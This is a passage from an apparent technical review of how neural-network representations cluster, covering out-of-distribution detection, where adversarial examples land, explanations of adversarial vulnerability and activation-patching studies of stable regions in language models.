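Here d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class c, computed after dividing the representation by its length, and α sets the weight of the variance. A higher score means a more familiar image. On ImageNet, adding the variance to the length-normalised distance raised the average AUROC from 0.878 to 0.886. Without the normalisation, adding the variance raised it much more, from 0.802 to 0.868, so the two corrections overlap. The variance alone scored only 0.599.

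One might expect the variance to catch images between clusters, because they have two small distances instead of one. In a fully collapsed network it doesn't. Suppose that the means are one unit from the common centre and that we measure each representation from the centre and scale it to length 1. With ordinary squared distances, the variance is then

Var_c(d_c) = 4ρ / (C − 1)

where C is the number of classes and ρ is the share of the representation's squared length in the directions that the class means span. A class mean has ρ = 1, and so does the midpoint of two means. With ten classes, both have a variance of 0.44. A representation at right angles to all the means has a variance of zero.

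The variance therefore measures how far a representation points away from all the class directions. Only the first term penalises the midpoint, whose squared distance to the nearest mean is 0.67 after scaling. Kim and Yoon prove more generally that familiar and unfamiliar images have equal variances only if the unfamiliar image lies entirely in the class directions. The result holds only approximately in practice because their detector uses Mahalanobis distance and doesn't subtract the common centre.

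The improvements were consistent with the same geometry, at 0.012 on ResNet-50 and Swin-B, which have more dimensions than classes, and 0.003 on ViT-B, which has fewer. MahaVar also needs a suitable α. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.1, and at 0.2 ResNet-50's AUROC on validation images fell from 0.928 to 0.893. Choosing α this way requires some unfamiliar images in advance. A version that uses a ratio instead of α did slightly better on ResNet-50, so these images may not be necessary.

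### Retraining networks to tighten the clusters

Comparing finished networks can't show whether collapse improves detection, because the networks differ in other ways. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) deliberately varied the degree of collapse. They inserted a two-layer projector between the main network and the classifier, fixed its weights in the evenly spread arrangement of neural collapse, and scaled its output to a constant length. They trained the networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them with the energy score on eight unfamiliar datasets.

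In the cleanest comparison, two VGG17 networks were trained the same way, except that one had a frozen projector and the other a trainable one. Freezing the projector tightened the clusters. With thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images the detector accepted fell from 74.0% to 65.1%. The error rate on familiar images also fell, from 15.1% to 12.6%. Removing only the length scaling loosened the clusters and raised the share of unfamiliar images accepted to 68.9%.

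These two comparisons support the claim that tighter clusters improve detection, but results from the other projectors complicate it. In the table, lower spread indicates tighter clusters, and lower unevenness indicates more evenly spaced means.

| Projector in VGG17 | Spread within classes | Unevenness of the means | Unfamiliar images accepted | Errors on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no length scaling | 0.579 | 0.538 | 68.9% | 12.7% |
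| Trainable | 0.498 | 0.515 | 74.0% | 15.1% |
| Frozen, two layers | 0.393 | 0.490 | 65.1% | 12.6% |
| Frozen, one layer | 0.375 | 0.649 | 87.4% | 12.9% |
| Frozen, wider | 0.320 | 0.667 | 69.7% | 13.5% |

Tightness alone doesn't determine detection. In the table, the one-layer projector had tighter clusters than the two-layer one but accepted 22 percentage points more unfamiliar images. Evenness doesn't explain the order of the acceptance rates either. In a small transformer, the full method reduced the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted from 90.2% to 83.2%, although the clusters became slightly looser.

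Harun and colleagues report larger improvements over ordinary networks, with the share of unfamiliar images accepted falling from 94.9% to 65.1% for VGG17 and from 97.4% to 69.7% for ResNet-18. But random guessing would accept 95%, so the energy score was useless on those ordinary networks, and a better detector might have left less room for improvement. The full method also replaced the usual normalisation layers and added a loss that spreads out the representations before the projector, so the networks differed in much more than tightness.

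In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) found the opposite with CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls each representation towards its class centre. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty, keeping the network design, random seed and detector design the same. The penalty tripled the ratio of between-class to within-class distance, from 2.5 to 7.5. Accuracy rose from 93.1% to 93.4%, but the average AUROC for detecting house numbers, CIFAR-100 photographs and noise fell from 0.948 to 0.937.

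The difference is small, and there was only one run without the penalty. Over five runs with it, the average AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The run without it scored higher than all five, which is suggestive, but a second run might not. The detector was a small network that Ray trained, partly on house numbers, to combine Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the class means and entropy. The penalty may have affected how well the network learnt to do this.

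Ray offers two explanations. Tight clusters may leave less room to separate unfamiliar inputs that fall between them, or they may make the covariance matrix unreliable, which would distort Mahalanobis distance. He tested neither, and the first is hard to reconcile with a ratio that tripled. He also didn't measure where the unfamiliar images landed, so the result isn't evidence that the images the detector missed fell between clusters.

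Yang and colleagues loosened the representations instead. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on each of their eight specialised datasets, with and without a "teacher", DINOv2, a network trained on a broad range of images. When they used the teacher, they stripped its representations of the directions that separate the known classes, and trained the ResNet-50 to predict what remained while it learnt the classes. Both versions had the same design, starting weights, classification loss and detectors, and neither used the teacher after training.

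The representations then used more directions in 39 of 40 cases. With the Mahalanobis detector set to catch 95% of images from other domains, the share of familiar images that it wrongly flagged fell from 25.6% to 13.9%. When the unfamiliar images came from withheld classes in the same domain, that share fell from 70.1% to 59.1%. Accuracy improved slightly on average, although it fell by 4.1 percentage points on yoga poses. Supervised contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together, instead raised the share of familiar images wrongly flagged, from 25.6% to 32.0% in the test with other domains and from 70.1% to 80.8% in the test with withheld classes.

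Yet the ResNet-50 also gained knowledge from a teacher trained on a wide range of images, which might have helped it detect unfamiliar images even if its clusters were just as tight. A comparison within DINOv2 avoids part of this problem, because the model already has such knowledge before fine-tuning. At that stage, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly flagged 1.1% of familiar images when it had to catch images from other domains, and 81.2% when it had to catch withheld classes. Fine-tuning on the known classes raised the first figure to 22.3% and lowered the second to 68.3%, so images from other domains became much harder to detect and withheld classes somewhat easier.

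### Training on points between classes

Mixup trains a network on many points in the gap between classes. It blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, so an image made of 60% cat and 40% dog gets a label of 0.6 cat and 0.4 dog. The network therefore learns to divide its confidence at such points.

Results for mixup depend on the measure. Ray cites work by Thulasidasan and colleagues in which mixup reduced overconfidence on unfamiliar images. But *A Systematic Analysis* describes a less favourable comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet ResNet-50 models with varying training recipes. Detection improved as accuracy rose from the adversarially trained models to the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that raised accuracy further with strong regularisation, such as mixup. These recipes may differ in other ways too, so the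 fall doesn't isolate mixup's effect.

Both findings can be true, because a network can become less confident about unfamiliar and familiar images alike, which leaves the two groups overlapping as much as before. Mixup also trains the network to treat points between classes as legitimate mixtures, so a detector may be less likely to flag an image there as unfamiliar. Similarly, density detectors rated ambiguous digits as typical after the networks had trained on them.

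Wang and colleagues' method, BootOOD, uses similar blends for the opposite purpose. It blends the representations of two images from different classes and treats the result as unfamiliar. An additional loss pulls the blends towards the common centre and away from the class directions, while familiar images keep their ordinary labels. Starting from standard ResNet-18 networks, BootOOD reached an AUROC on near images of 0.924 for CIFAR-10, 0.831 for CIFAR-100 and 0.842 for ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the best detector that Wang and colleagues tested on an ordinary network reached 0.816. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 77.2% to 78.9% on CIFAR-100.

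Part of this advantage comes from the choice of score. Wang and colleagues used length for CIFAR-10, entropy for CIFAR-100 and confidence for ImageNet-200. With entropy, the CIFAR-10 result would have been 0.883, lower than the 0.907 that nearest-neighbour distance achieved on an ordinary network. The additional training also helped, since removing the losses that control length reduced detection on CIFAR-100 by 4.2%. Showing that the position of the blends matters would also require comparing this network with one trained on artificial points outside the clusters but not between them.

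### Why the results conflict

Tightening clusters affects both familiar and unfamiliar images. Suppose that the familiar images of a class have a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, and that unfamiliar images have the same spread but a mean 2 units away. A detector that uses position along this direction has an AUROC of 0.92. If retraining halves the spread of both groups and leaves their means in place, the AUROC rises to 0.998. If retraining also moves the unfamiliar mean to 0.5 units from the familiar mean, the AUROC falls to 0.76, even though the familiar cluster is just as tight.

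Whether tighter clusters help therefore depends on how far the same training moves unfamiliar images towards them. Harun and colleagues trained on 100 varied classes, which encourages a network to keep many kinds of visual feature. A network that separates six kinds of tissue needs far fewer, and tightening its clusters may remove the features that would distinguish a satellite photograph from tissue. In two of Yang and colleagues' eight datasets, rocks and household waste, the images within each class varied widely, and the networks kept many more directions on these datasets even with ordinary training.

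The choice of detector also matters. Harun and colleagues used the energy score, which depends only on the class scores, while Ray's detector relied partly on Mahalanobis distance. In *A Systematic Analysis*, the energy score was among the best detectors on strongly collapsed networks and Mahalanobis distance rarely was, so tighter clusters could help the energy score while harming Mahalanobis distance. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the teacher improved the energy score too.

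An experiment could settle much of this by training the same network at several degrees of cluster tightness, with several random seeds for each, and testing every version with both detectors. It should also record where the unfamiliar images land, because none of these retraining studies separates images that land between clusters from the rest. Their results therefore concern clusters in general.

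These studies offer some evidence that wider gaps do little to prevent ordinary mistakes. Harun and colleagues' full method reduced the spread within classes by about half in VGG17 and by more than two thirds in ResNet-18, yet errors on familiar images rose slightly, from 12.2% to 12.6% in VGG17 and from 15.4% to 16.1% in ResNet-18. CenterLoss tripled Ray's ratio but raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. If narrow gaps caused a large share of misclassifications, these changes would probably have prevented more of them. The frozen projector produced fewer errors than a trainable one, but the version without length scaling had almost the same error rate even though its clusters were the loosest in the table.

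### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better confidence or distance scores can't solve the underlying problem. A classifier learns only what distinguishes its own classes. If a photograph of an aeroplane contains features that distinguish cats from dogs, a cat-and-dog classifier may confidently call it a cat. Confidence measures whether the known classes are hard to tell apart, and distance measures whether the features are unusual, but neither measures whether the image comes from a different source than the training data. Confidence scores can therefore flag an ambiguous pet, and distance scores an unusual one, even though both are cats or dogs, and both scores can miss the aeroplane.

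Li and colleagues conclude that larger models, more data, combined scores and training on examples of unfamiliar images don't remove this mismatch. Yang and colleagues' linear model supports the central point, since any detector that uses only an input's representation gives the same score to two inputs that share one.

Defenders of these detectors can reply that most systems need a way to detect answers that are likely to be wrong, not images from a new source. A cat drawn in an unfamiliar style comes from a new source, but if the network labels it correctly, rejecting it gains nothing. By this standard, uncertainty about an ambiguous pet is a good reason to abstain, wherever the image came from. *A Systematic Analysis* follows earlier work that evaluates detectors partly by this standard.

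The reply doesn't apply to the aeroplane, because every answer the classifier can give for it is wrong. For such images, the defence depends on how often they go undetected. An AUROC of 0.94 on far images shows that detectors separate most of them from familiar ones in standard tests, though without a guarantee. The defence is much weaker for unseen classes from the same domain. In tests by Yang and colleagues, even the best combinations of training and detector had to flag an average of 59% of familiar images to catch 95% of the images from those classes.

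## Where adversarial examples land

An adversarial example starts as an image that the network classifies correctly, and the attack has to move its representation across a decision boundary. In the most detailed experiments on where these representations land, most crossed the gap between clusters and ended up near another class. If they had stopped just past the boundary, they would have been between clusters, and the network's low confidence would have revealed them.

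### From one cluster to another

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 until their clusters collapsed. They then attacked the training images with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the pixels in small steps that raise the network's loss. The attack changed each pixel value by a total of at most 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%, and reduced accuracy from 100% to zero.

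In a control test, random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 barely affected the clusters, even though it was at least as large overall as the attack. The attack's effect on the clusters must therefore depend on the direction of the change, not just its size.

The regular arrangement of the clusters disappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true class, but much of it returned when they grouped the images by the network's wrong answers. For example, the average representation of images that the network mistook for trucks lay in nearly the same direction from the common centre as that of real trucks. Su and colleagues describe these angles as generally small and give 11.4 degrees as a reference, compared with 96.4 degrees between two class means. A point midway between two class means would be 48.2 degrees from each.

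The attack was designed only to raise the loss on the correct class, which doesn't by itself explain this result. In the earlier example of a collapsed network with ten classes, an image of class A has a loss of 10.0 if its representation moves to the mean of class B. If it moves to the point directly opposite the mean of A, at the same distance from the centre, its loss is higher, at 12.2, and the other nine classes tie at 11% each. The attacked images still ended up near single wrong classes, perhaps because small pixel changes can move a representation to some positions more easily than to others.

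Su and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which pushed the images of each class towards the next class on the list and succeeded on every image. The averages of the attacked groups were again evenly spaced in angle, but their distances from the common centre varied, and the images within each group remained widely spread. The attacks therefore moved images in the direction of another cluster but did not pack them as tightly as that cluster's real members.

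Such images would rarely be detectable from confidence. In the ten-class example, a representation 11.4 degrees from the mean of B towards A gets 99.9% confidence for B at the normal distance from the centre, and 93% at half that distance. But the measured angles are group averages, so some individual images may have stopped in the gap. The main results also concern training images, which cluster more tightly than new images. Tests on CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet gave similar results.

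### On the way through the network

The shift happens gradually across layers. In the early layers of the ordinary networks, attacked images were as clustered as clean ones. At each layer, Su and colleagues classified images by the nearest class mean. In early layers, this method was right on roughly 40% of the attacked images, compared with 10% for random guessing and 0% for the full network. But the attack targeted the network's final answer, so this result doesn't show that an early-layer classifier would withstand an attack aimed at it.

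Other measurements show the same progression. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) classified attacked images by their nearest neighbours at different depths in the network. Accuracy dropped with depth, and in the deep layers the images lay within the wrong classes. *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022) found that attacked images gradually moved away from their original class and approached the wrong one late in the network. Even before the attack, the images were closer on average to that wrong class than to the other wrong classes. An image's original position therefore partly indicates which wrong class an attack will lead to, even if it starts well inside its own cluster.

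Where an adversarial example lands also depends on the attack. *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs* (2021) mapped attacked CIFAR-10 images in a low-dimensional space. Many attacked cars landed in the truck cluster. But the CW attack, which made only very small changes, left many aeroplanes just outside the aeroplane cluster, some of them in a region with few ordinary images. Low-dimensional maps can distort distances, but the pattern makes sense because an attack that stops as soon as the answer changes should leave more images near the boundary than one that keeps raising the loss.

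Closeness to a boundary isn't a reliable sign of an attack either. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) measured how much an image must change before the network's answer changes. This distance averaged 0.37 for adversarial examples and 0.27 for natural images, so a rule that flags the images closest to a boundary would tend to flag natural ones first.

### Robust training with and without tight clusters

If tight, evenly spaced clusters protected networks from attack, the ordinary networks of Su and colleagues should have been robust. They also trained networks with two methods that do provide some protection:

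- *Adversarial training* attacks the current network at every step of training and updates it on the attacked images, with their correct labels.
- *TRADES* trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's probabilities for an attacked image differ from those for the clean one.

The TRADES loss is

cross-entropy on the clean image + β · KL(probabilities for the clean image, probabilities for the attacked image)

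KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The constant β, which Su and colleagues set to 6, controls how much the penalty counts.

| Training method | Accuracy on attacked training images | Clusters of clean images | Representations of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | Tight and evenly spaced | Near the directions of wrong classes |
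| Adversarial training | 100% | Tight and evenly spaced | Around the correct class means, slightly more spread out |
| TRADES | Close to 100% | Much looser, unevenly spaced | Much looser, unevenly spaced |

With adversarial training, the clean and attacked images formed two sets of clusters with almost identical means. With TRADES, the networks measured about ten times as far from full collapse, even though both parts of the loss approached zero. Su and colleagues conclude that robust classification doesn't require neural collapse. The ordinary networks show that collapse isn't enough for robustness either.

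These results are evidence against the idea that tight clusters cause robustness, but distances inside the network can still matter. A wide gap between clusters can protect a network only if small changes to an image can't move its representation across the gap. Suppose the permitted pixel changes can move a representation by at most a distance s. If the image starts at its class mean in a collapsed network, an attack must fail when s is less than half the distance to the nearest other mean. Ordinary training tightens the clusters without limiting s. Both robust methods penalise a network whose answers change under attack, which encourages a small s relative to the gap.

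The protection was also much weaker on new images. The robust networks classified fewer than 40% of attacked test images correctly, and the representations of these images no longer formed the regular arrangement.

More recent papers disagree about the best arrangement. *3D-ANC* (2025) spreads the class centres evenly to try to improve the robustness of networks that recognise 3D objects from sets of points. *CCAR* (2026) argues that the even arrangement of neural collapse mixes information across all dimensions, and proposes a block structure that concentrates it instead. According to the paper, the nearly unused regions between the blocks absorb an attack's changes. Su and colleagues' ordinary networks had even spacing and still failed on every attacked image, which counts against any claim that even spacing alone provides robustness. Su and colleagues didn't test the block structure, so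 their results aren't evidence for it.

### Images that leave the data manifold

One possible explanation for why such small changes can move representations so far is that they push images off the *data manifold*, the thin surface that natural images occupy within the space of all possible pixel values. The network wasn't trained on any images away from this surface, so its outputs there may be arbitrary.

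*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that during training, the network places its boundary close to the surface and bends it gently around the training images, creating shallow dimples. In this model, an attack moves an image a tiny distance off the surface to the boundary, then about the same distance past it. This would explain why the change that makes the network classify a cat as guacamole looks like random specks and nothing like guacamole.

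Testing the idea requires knowing where the manifold is. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used SineNet, an artificial dataset of curves in two classes. A formula generates each image and its true label, so an attack can search only valid images. After training on 66 million images, the network made most of its ordinary errors close to the true boundary between the classes, where the images are objectively difficult. Unrestricted attacks still found many adversarial examples. When the researchers restricted the attack to valid images, or included small pixel changes in the training data, its effectiveness fell by more than 90%.

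The attacks that still worked did so on a limited set of images, which were closer to the true boundary and harder for people to classify. For SineNet, most adversarial examples came from leaving the manifold, and the rest came from nearly ambiguous images. Only the nearly ambiguous images fit the suspicion about inputs between categories, and they were between the true classes. The experiment didn't measure their positions inside the network.

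### Errors close to typical points

Leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones.

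Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors without leaving the sphere that a point came from, and they still found some. Each error was a valid and unambiguous member of its class, because a point's distance from the centre determines its class exactly. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a given point, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

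They also proved that any classifier with a small but non-zero error rate must have errors close to most points. If μ is the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong and n is the number of dimensions, the average distance d to the nearest error is at most about

d = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this gives 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only increases it to 0.21. The reason is that most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point one chooses as the pole. Even if all the errors form a single cap around one pole, the cap has to extend nearly to the equator to cover 1% of the surface.

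However, the theorem doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable. A simpler network whose form matched the problem learnt a perfect boundary from unlimited training data and had no adversarial examples. When trained on one million points, it still made no errors on 20 million random points, but most of its 500 coefficients were wrong and it had adversarial examples.

The sphere and SineNet results may differ because of dimension. The sphere's surface has 499 dimensions, and when Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer than 100, their search found no errors. SineNet's curves may vary in far fewer ways. Real photographs have no known formula, so it is unclear which dataset resembles them more.

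High dimensions also help to explain why noise had so little effect in the experiments of Su and colleagues. In a space of n dimensions, a random step of length r moves an image only about r/√n in any particular direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a random step must be about 55 times as long as a step aimed straight at a boundary to move the image equally far towards it.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared attacks with random changes on networks that each distinguished two CIFAR-10 classes. An attack could change the answer for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable images. Random changes up to twice as large as the smallest successful attack altered the answer for 0.17% of the images. The figure was 2.6% for changes up to five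 times as large and 41% for changes up to ten times as large.

The last figure is too high for a flat boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, 2,000 random steps, each ten times the shortest distance to a flat boundary, would cross it for fewer than one image in 10,000. Real boundaries must therefore curve around many images or come close to them in many directions. Even so, a network can pass tests with random noise and still be easy to attack.

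### Interference between features

A third explanation starts from how networks store information. A network often represents more features than its layer has dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*. If each feature corresponds to a direction, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. For features with directions f_i of length 1 and strengths a_i, the network reads feature j as

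a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (f_i · f_j)

Interference is the sum of what other active features add to a feature's reading because they overlap with it. It is usually small on ordinary inputs because few features are active, but an attacker can make it large by coordinating many tiny changes. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

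*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed in small artificial networks, though its researchers hesitated to extend this to real ones. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the relationship in both directions. Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and made the networks more vulnerable, apart from a dip when pairs of features took opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

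In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making a network more robust reduces superposition. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which break a representation down into many possible features with only a few active at once, to ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' representations better, which suggests less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the explanation that superposition makes networks vulnerable, but reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition, and adversarial training may change other properties that make representations easier to reconstruct. Even if making a network robust reduces superposition, that doesn't show that superposition caused the vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis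 acknowledge that other causes may contribute.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks themselves. In a linear toy network, the most effective change for turning class j into class k is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input, and w_j and w_k are the weight vectors of the two classes. The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Interference also explained why an attack on one network often works on another. Attacks transferred in 98% of cases between toy networks with nearly identical feature arrangements, but in only 5% between networks whose arrangements varied freely.

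They then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. On CIFAR-10, they used the angles between the class weight vectors to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer, but 0.16 with ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to a narrow layer because it reduced the number of dimensions the network used.

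Interference in the last layer alone can't explain the attacks on collapsed networks. Under full collapse, every other class's weight vector has the same overlap with w_j as with w_k, so its overlap with w_k − w_j is zero. The ordinary networks of Su and colleagues were close to this arrangement and still failed on every attacked image. If interference caused those failures, it probably happened in earlier layers, where the features aren't classes and researchers have to discover them first.

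Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They point out that interference and the manifold explanation are compatible, because attacks that exploit interference activate features in combinations that natural images don't produce. None of the three explanations requires an image to start or finish between clusters.

### Detecting attacks by distance

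If attacked images land inside the wrong cluster, distance to the nearest class mean can't distinguish them from that cluster's real members. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020) report this problem for MNIST in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*. On two-dimensional maps, the attacked digits formed their own clusters, which overlapped with those of clean digits in both an ordinary classifier and networks with three existing defences.

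Yet Mahalanobis distance was good at detecting adversarial images in the comparison by Weiss and colleagues. Measurements by Su and colleagues suggest how both results can be true. The representations of their attacked images pointed in nearly the same direction as the wrong class, but they varied in distance from the centre and formed loose groups. A detector that accounts for the usual spread of a cluster may detect these differences even where a map shows an overlap. Dividing each representation by its length, which helps with unfamiliar photographs, would remove one of these differences.

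Detectors that do well in standard tests can still fail against attackers who know how they work. Joe and colleagues therefore tried to change where attacked images land. Their network has one Gaussian cluster for each class and one more for adversarial examples, centred at the origin, which is equally far from all the class centres. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Attack the current network. Label the successful attacks "adversarial", and give the failed ones their original class.

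2. Update the network so that clean images, failed attacks and successful attacks all move towards the centres of their assigned clusters.

After training, the detector flags any image that is too far from its nearest class centre, with a separate threshold for each class that rejects 1% of clean images. Joe and colleagues tested it against seven kinds of attack, including some by attackers who knew exactly how the defence worked. They measured the share of images for which an attack both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. Compared with existing detectors, their method improved the worst-case result by up to 45% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10.

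Early layers might also help detect attacks. A trust score computed there falls below 1 when the network's final answer isn't the nearest class, and the 40% accuracy that early layers kept under attack suggests this would happen for some attacked images. But early layers separate clean images less well than later layers do, so such a detector could raise many false alarms.

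## Moving language-model activations from one region to another

An attack on an image classifier changes a representation indirectly, by changing pixels. Researchers with access to a network's internals can change the representation directly. In language models, they move the activations for one prompt towards those for another and record when the output changes. These experiments change the position of the activations without changing the network, so they come closer than retraining to the intervention needed to test whether falling between clusters makes a model unreliable.

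### Patching in a point between two prompts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. Most current models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each layer adds its output to these numbers. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward part, or MLP, processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the numbers for the final token determine the probabilities for the next token.

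*Activation patching* replaces some of these numbers while the model runs. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, used it to insert points between two prompts:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the last token's activations after the first layer. Call them A and B.

2. Run the model on the first prompt again, but replace A with A + t(B − A), where t is between 0 and 1.

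3. Let the remaining layers, F, run as usual, and measure how far the final activations are from those of the unmodified run:

d(t) = ‖F(A + t(B − A)) − F(A)‖

4. Repeat this for 50 evenly spaced values of t.

Dividing d(t) by d(1) gives a curve that starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the output changed steadily, the slope would be 1 everywhere. At a slope of 10, the whole change would fit into a tenth of the line.

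One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The most likely next word is "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. In Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, the output barely changed near either end of the line between the two prompts' activations and jumped in between. The difference between the scores for "quiet" and "a" followed a similar curve, so the jump affected the model's prediction. For two sentences that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues infer that dissimilar prompts lie in separate *stable regions*, within which small changes to the activations barely alter the output, and that similar prompts probably share a region.

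The flat stretches are better evidence than the straight line. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve end at 1 regardless of the size of the total change, so a straight curve alone doesn't show that two prompts lead to nearly the same output.

### Size, training and the last token

Janiak and colleagues then took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books and tested five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In both model families, the typical jump was sharper in larger models. The change was almost linear in models with random weights and became sharper during training, so the regions are learned. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception.

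The regions are also much larger than the flat-sided regions in Hein and colleagues' theorem. As activations moved from one prompt to another, the output usually jumped once, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched between positive and negative.

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions match differences in meaning, but their examples also fit a simpler explanation, that the boundaries separate words more than meanings. Pairs whose slope stayed below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, while pairs whose slope exceeded 10 ended in different ones. One of the low-slope pairs was "And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", which have little in common except the last word. After only one layer, the activations may still mainly represent that word.

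For the unrelated pairs, the end of the line corresponds to neither prompt. At t = 1, the model has the second prompt's activations for the last token but still attends to the first prompt's earlier tokens. Pairs such as "very" and "in" don't have this problem because their earlier words are identical.

### How layers make the jump sharper

Heimersheim and Mendel had found the same flat stretches in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), they rotated activations in random directions while keeping their length constant. The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Activations drawn at random from a normal distribution had no such plateau. Heimersheim and Mendel caution that this may only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual activations.

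Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the jump through the layers of GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper as the number of layers between the inserted activation and the measurement increased. When they froze the output of the MLPs at its average along the line, the plateaus disappeared. Freezing attention in the same way had little effect. The MLPs also responded most strongly to small changes at the boundary. Points that started evenly spaced along the line moved towards the two ends as they passed through the model.

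A made-up example shows why plateaus and sharp boundaries belong together. Let s be an activation's position between prompt A at 0 and prompt B at 1, and suppose that each layer changes it to

3s² − 2s³

This formula leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 where they are and moves all other points towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. After five layers, a point that started at 0.4 is at 0.03. Points that started at 0.49 and 0.51 are at 0.42 and 0.58, so the distance between them has grown almost eightfold. The formula corrects most displaced points, but it also makes the output very sensitive to small differences near the middle.

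If real layers work like this, an activation that starts between two regions may look like an ordinary member of one of them by the last layer. A detector that measures position only at that layer could miss the activation, which is another reason to compare the last layer with earlier ones.

### Natural and synthetic activations

If later layers corrected every unusual activation in the same way, the regions might have little to do with what the model has learnt. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared activations from real text with synthetic ones in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They made the synthetic activations in three ways:

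- *Norm-matched* activations point in random directions but have realistic lengths.
- *Shuffled* activations take each number from a different real activation.
- *Gaussian* activations come from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

To map the surroundings of an activation x, Finlayson and colleagues moved it around a circle centred at the origin:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

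Here x̂ is x divided by its length, u is a direction at right angles to it, and θ is the angle of rotation. Every point on the circle has the same length, so any difference in the output comes from direction. The researchers passed the circle through one or more layers and measured growth and speed. *Growth* is the length of the output divided by the length of the original activation. *Speed* is how fast the output moves as θ changes, so low speed means the layers squeeze nearby points together.

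Natural activations grew moderately, often slightly more than their immediate surroundings. Gaussian and shuffled activations also lay in a wide area of low growth, but not on a small peak within it, and in many layers they shrank. At the best layer of each model, a threshold on growth separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC of 0.965 to 0.997. The separation depended on the layer, and at the last layer tested in Qwen the AUROC was 0.478, slightly worse than guessing.

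As synthetic activations passed through more layers of Llama, their growth became more like that of natural activations. The norm-matched activations moved into a low-growth area almost immediately, and the shuffled ones eventually reached a small peak of their own. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this drift as error correction. However, similar growth is only indirect evidence that a synthetic activation has moved to a natural region, because activations in very different places can grow at the same rate.

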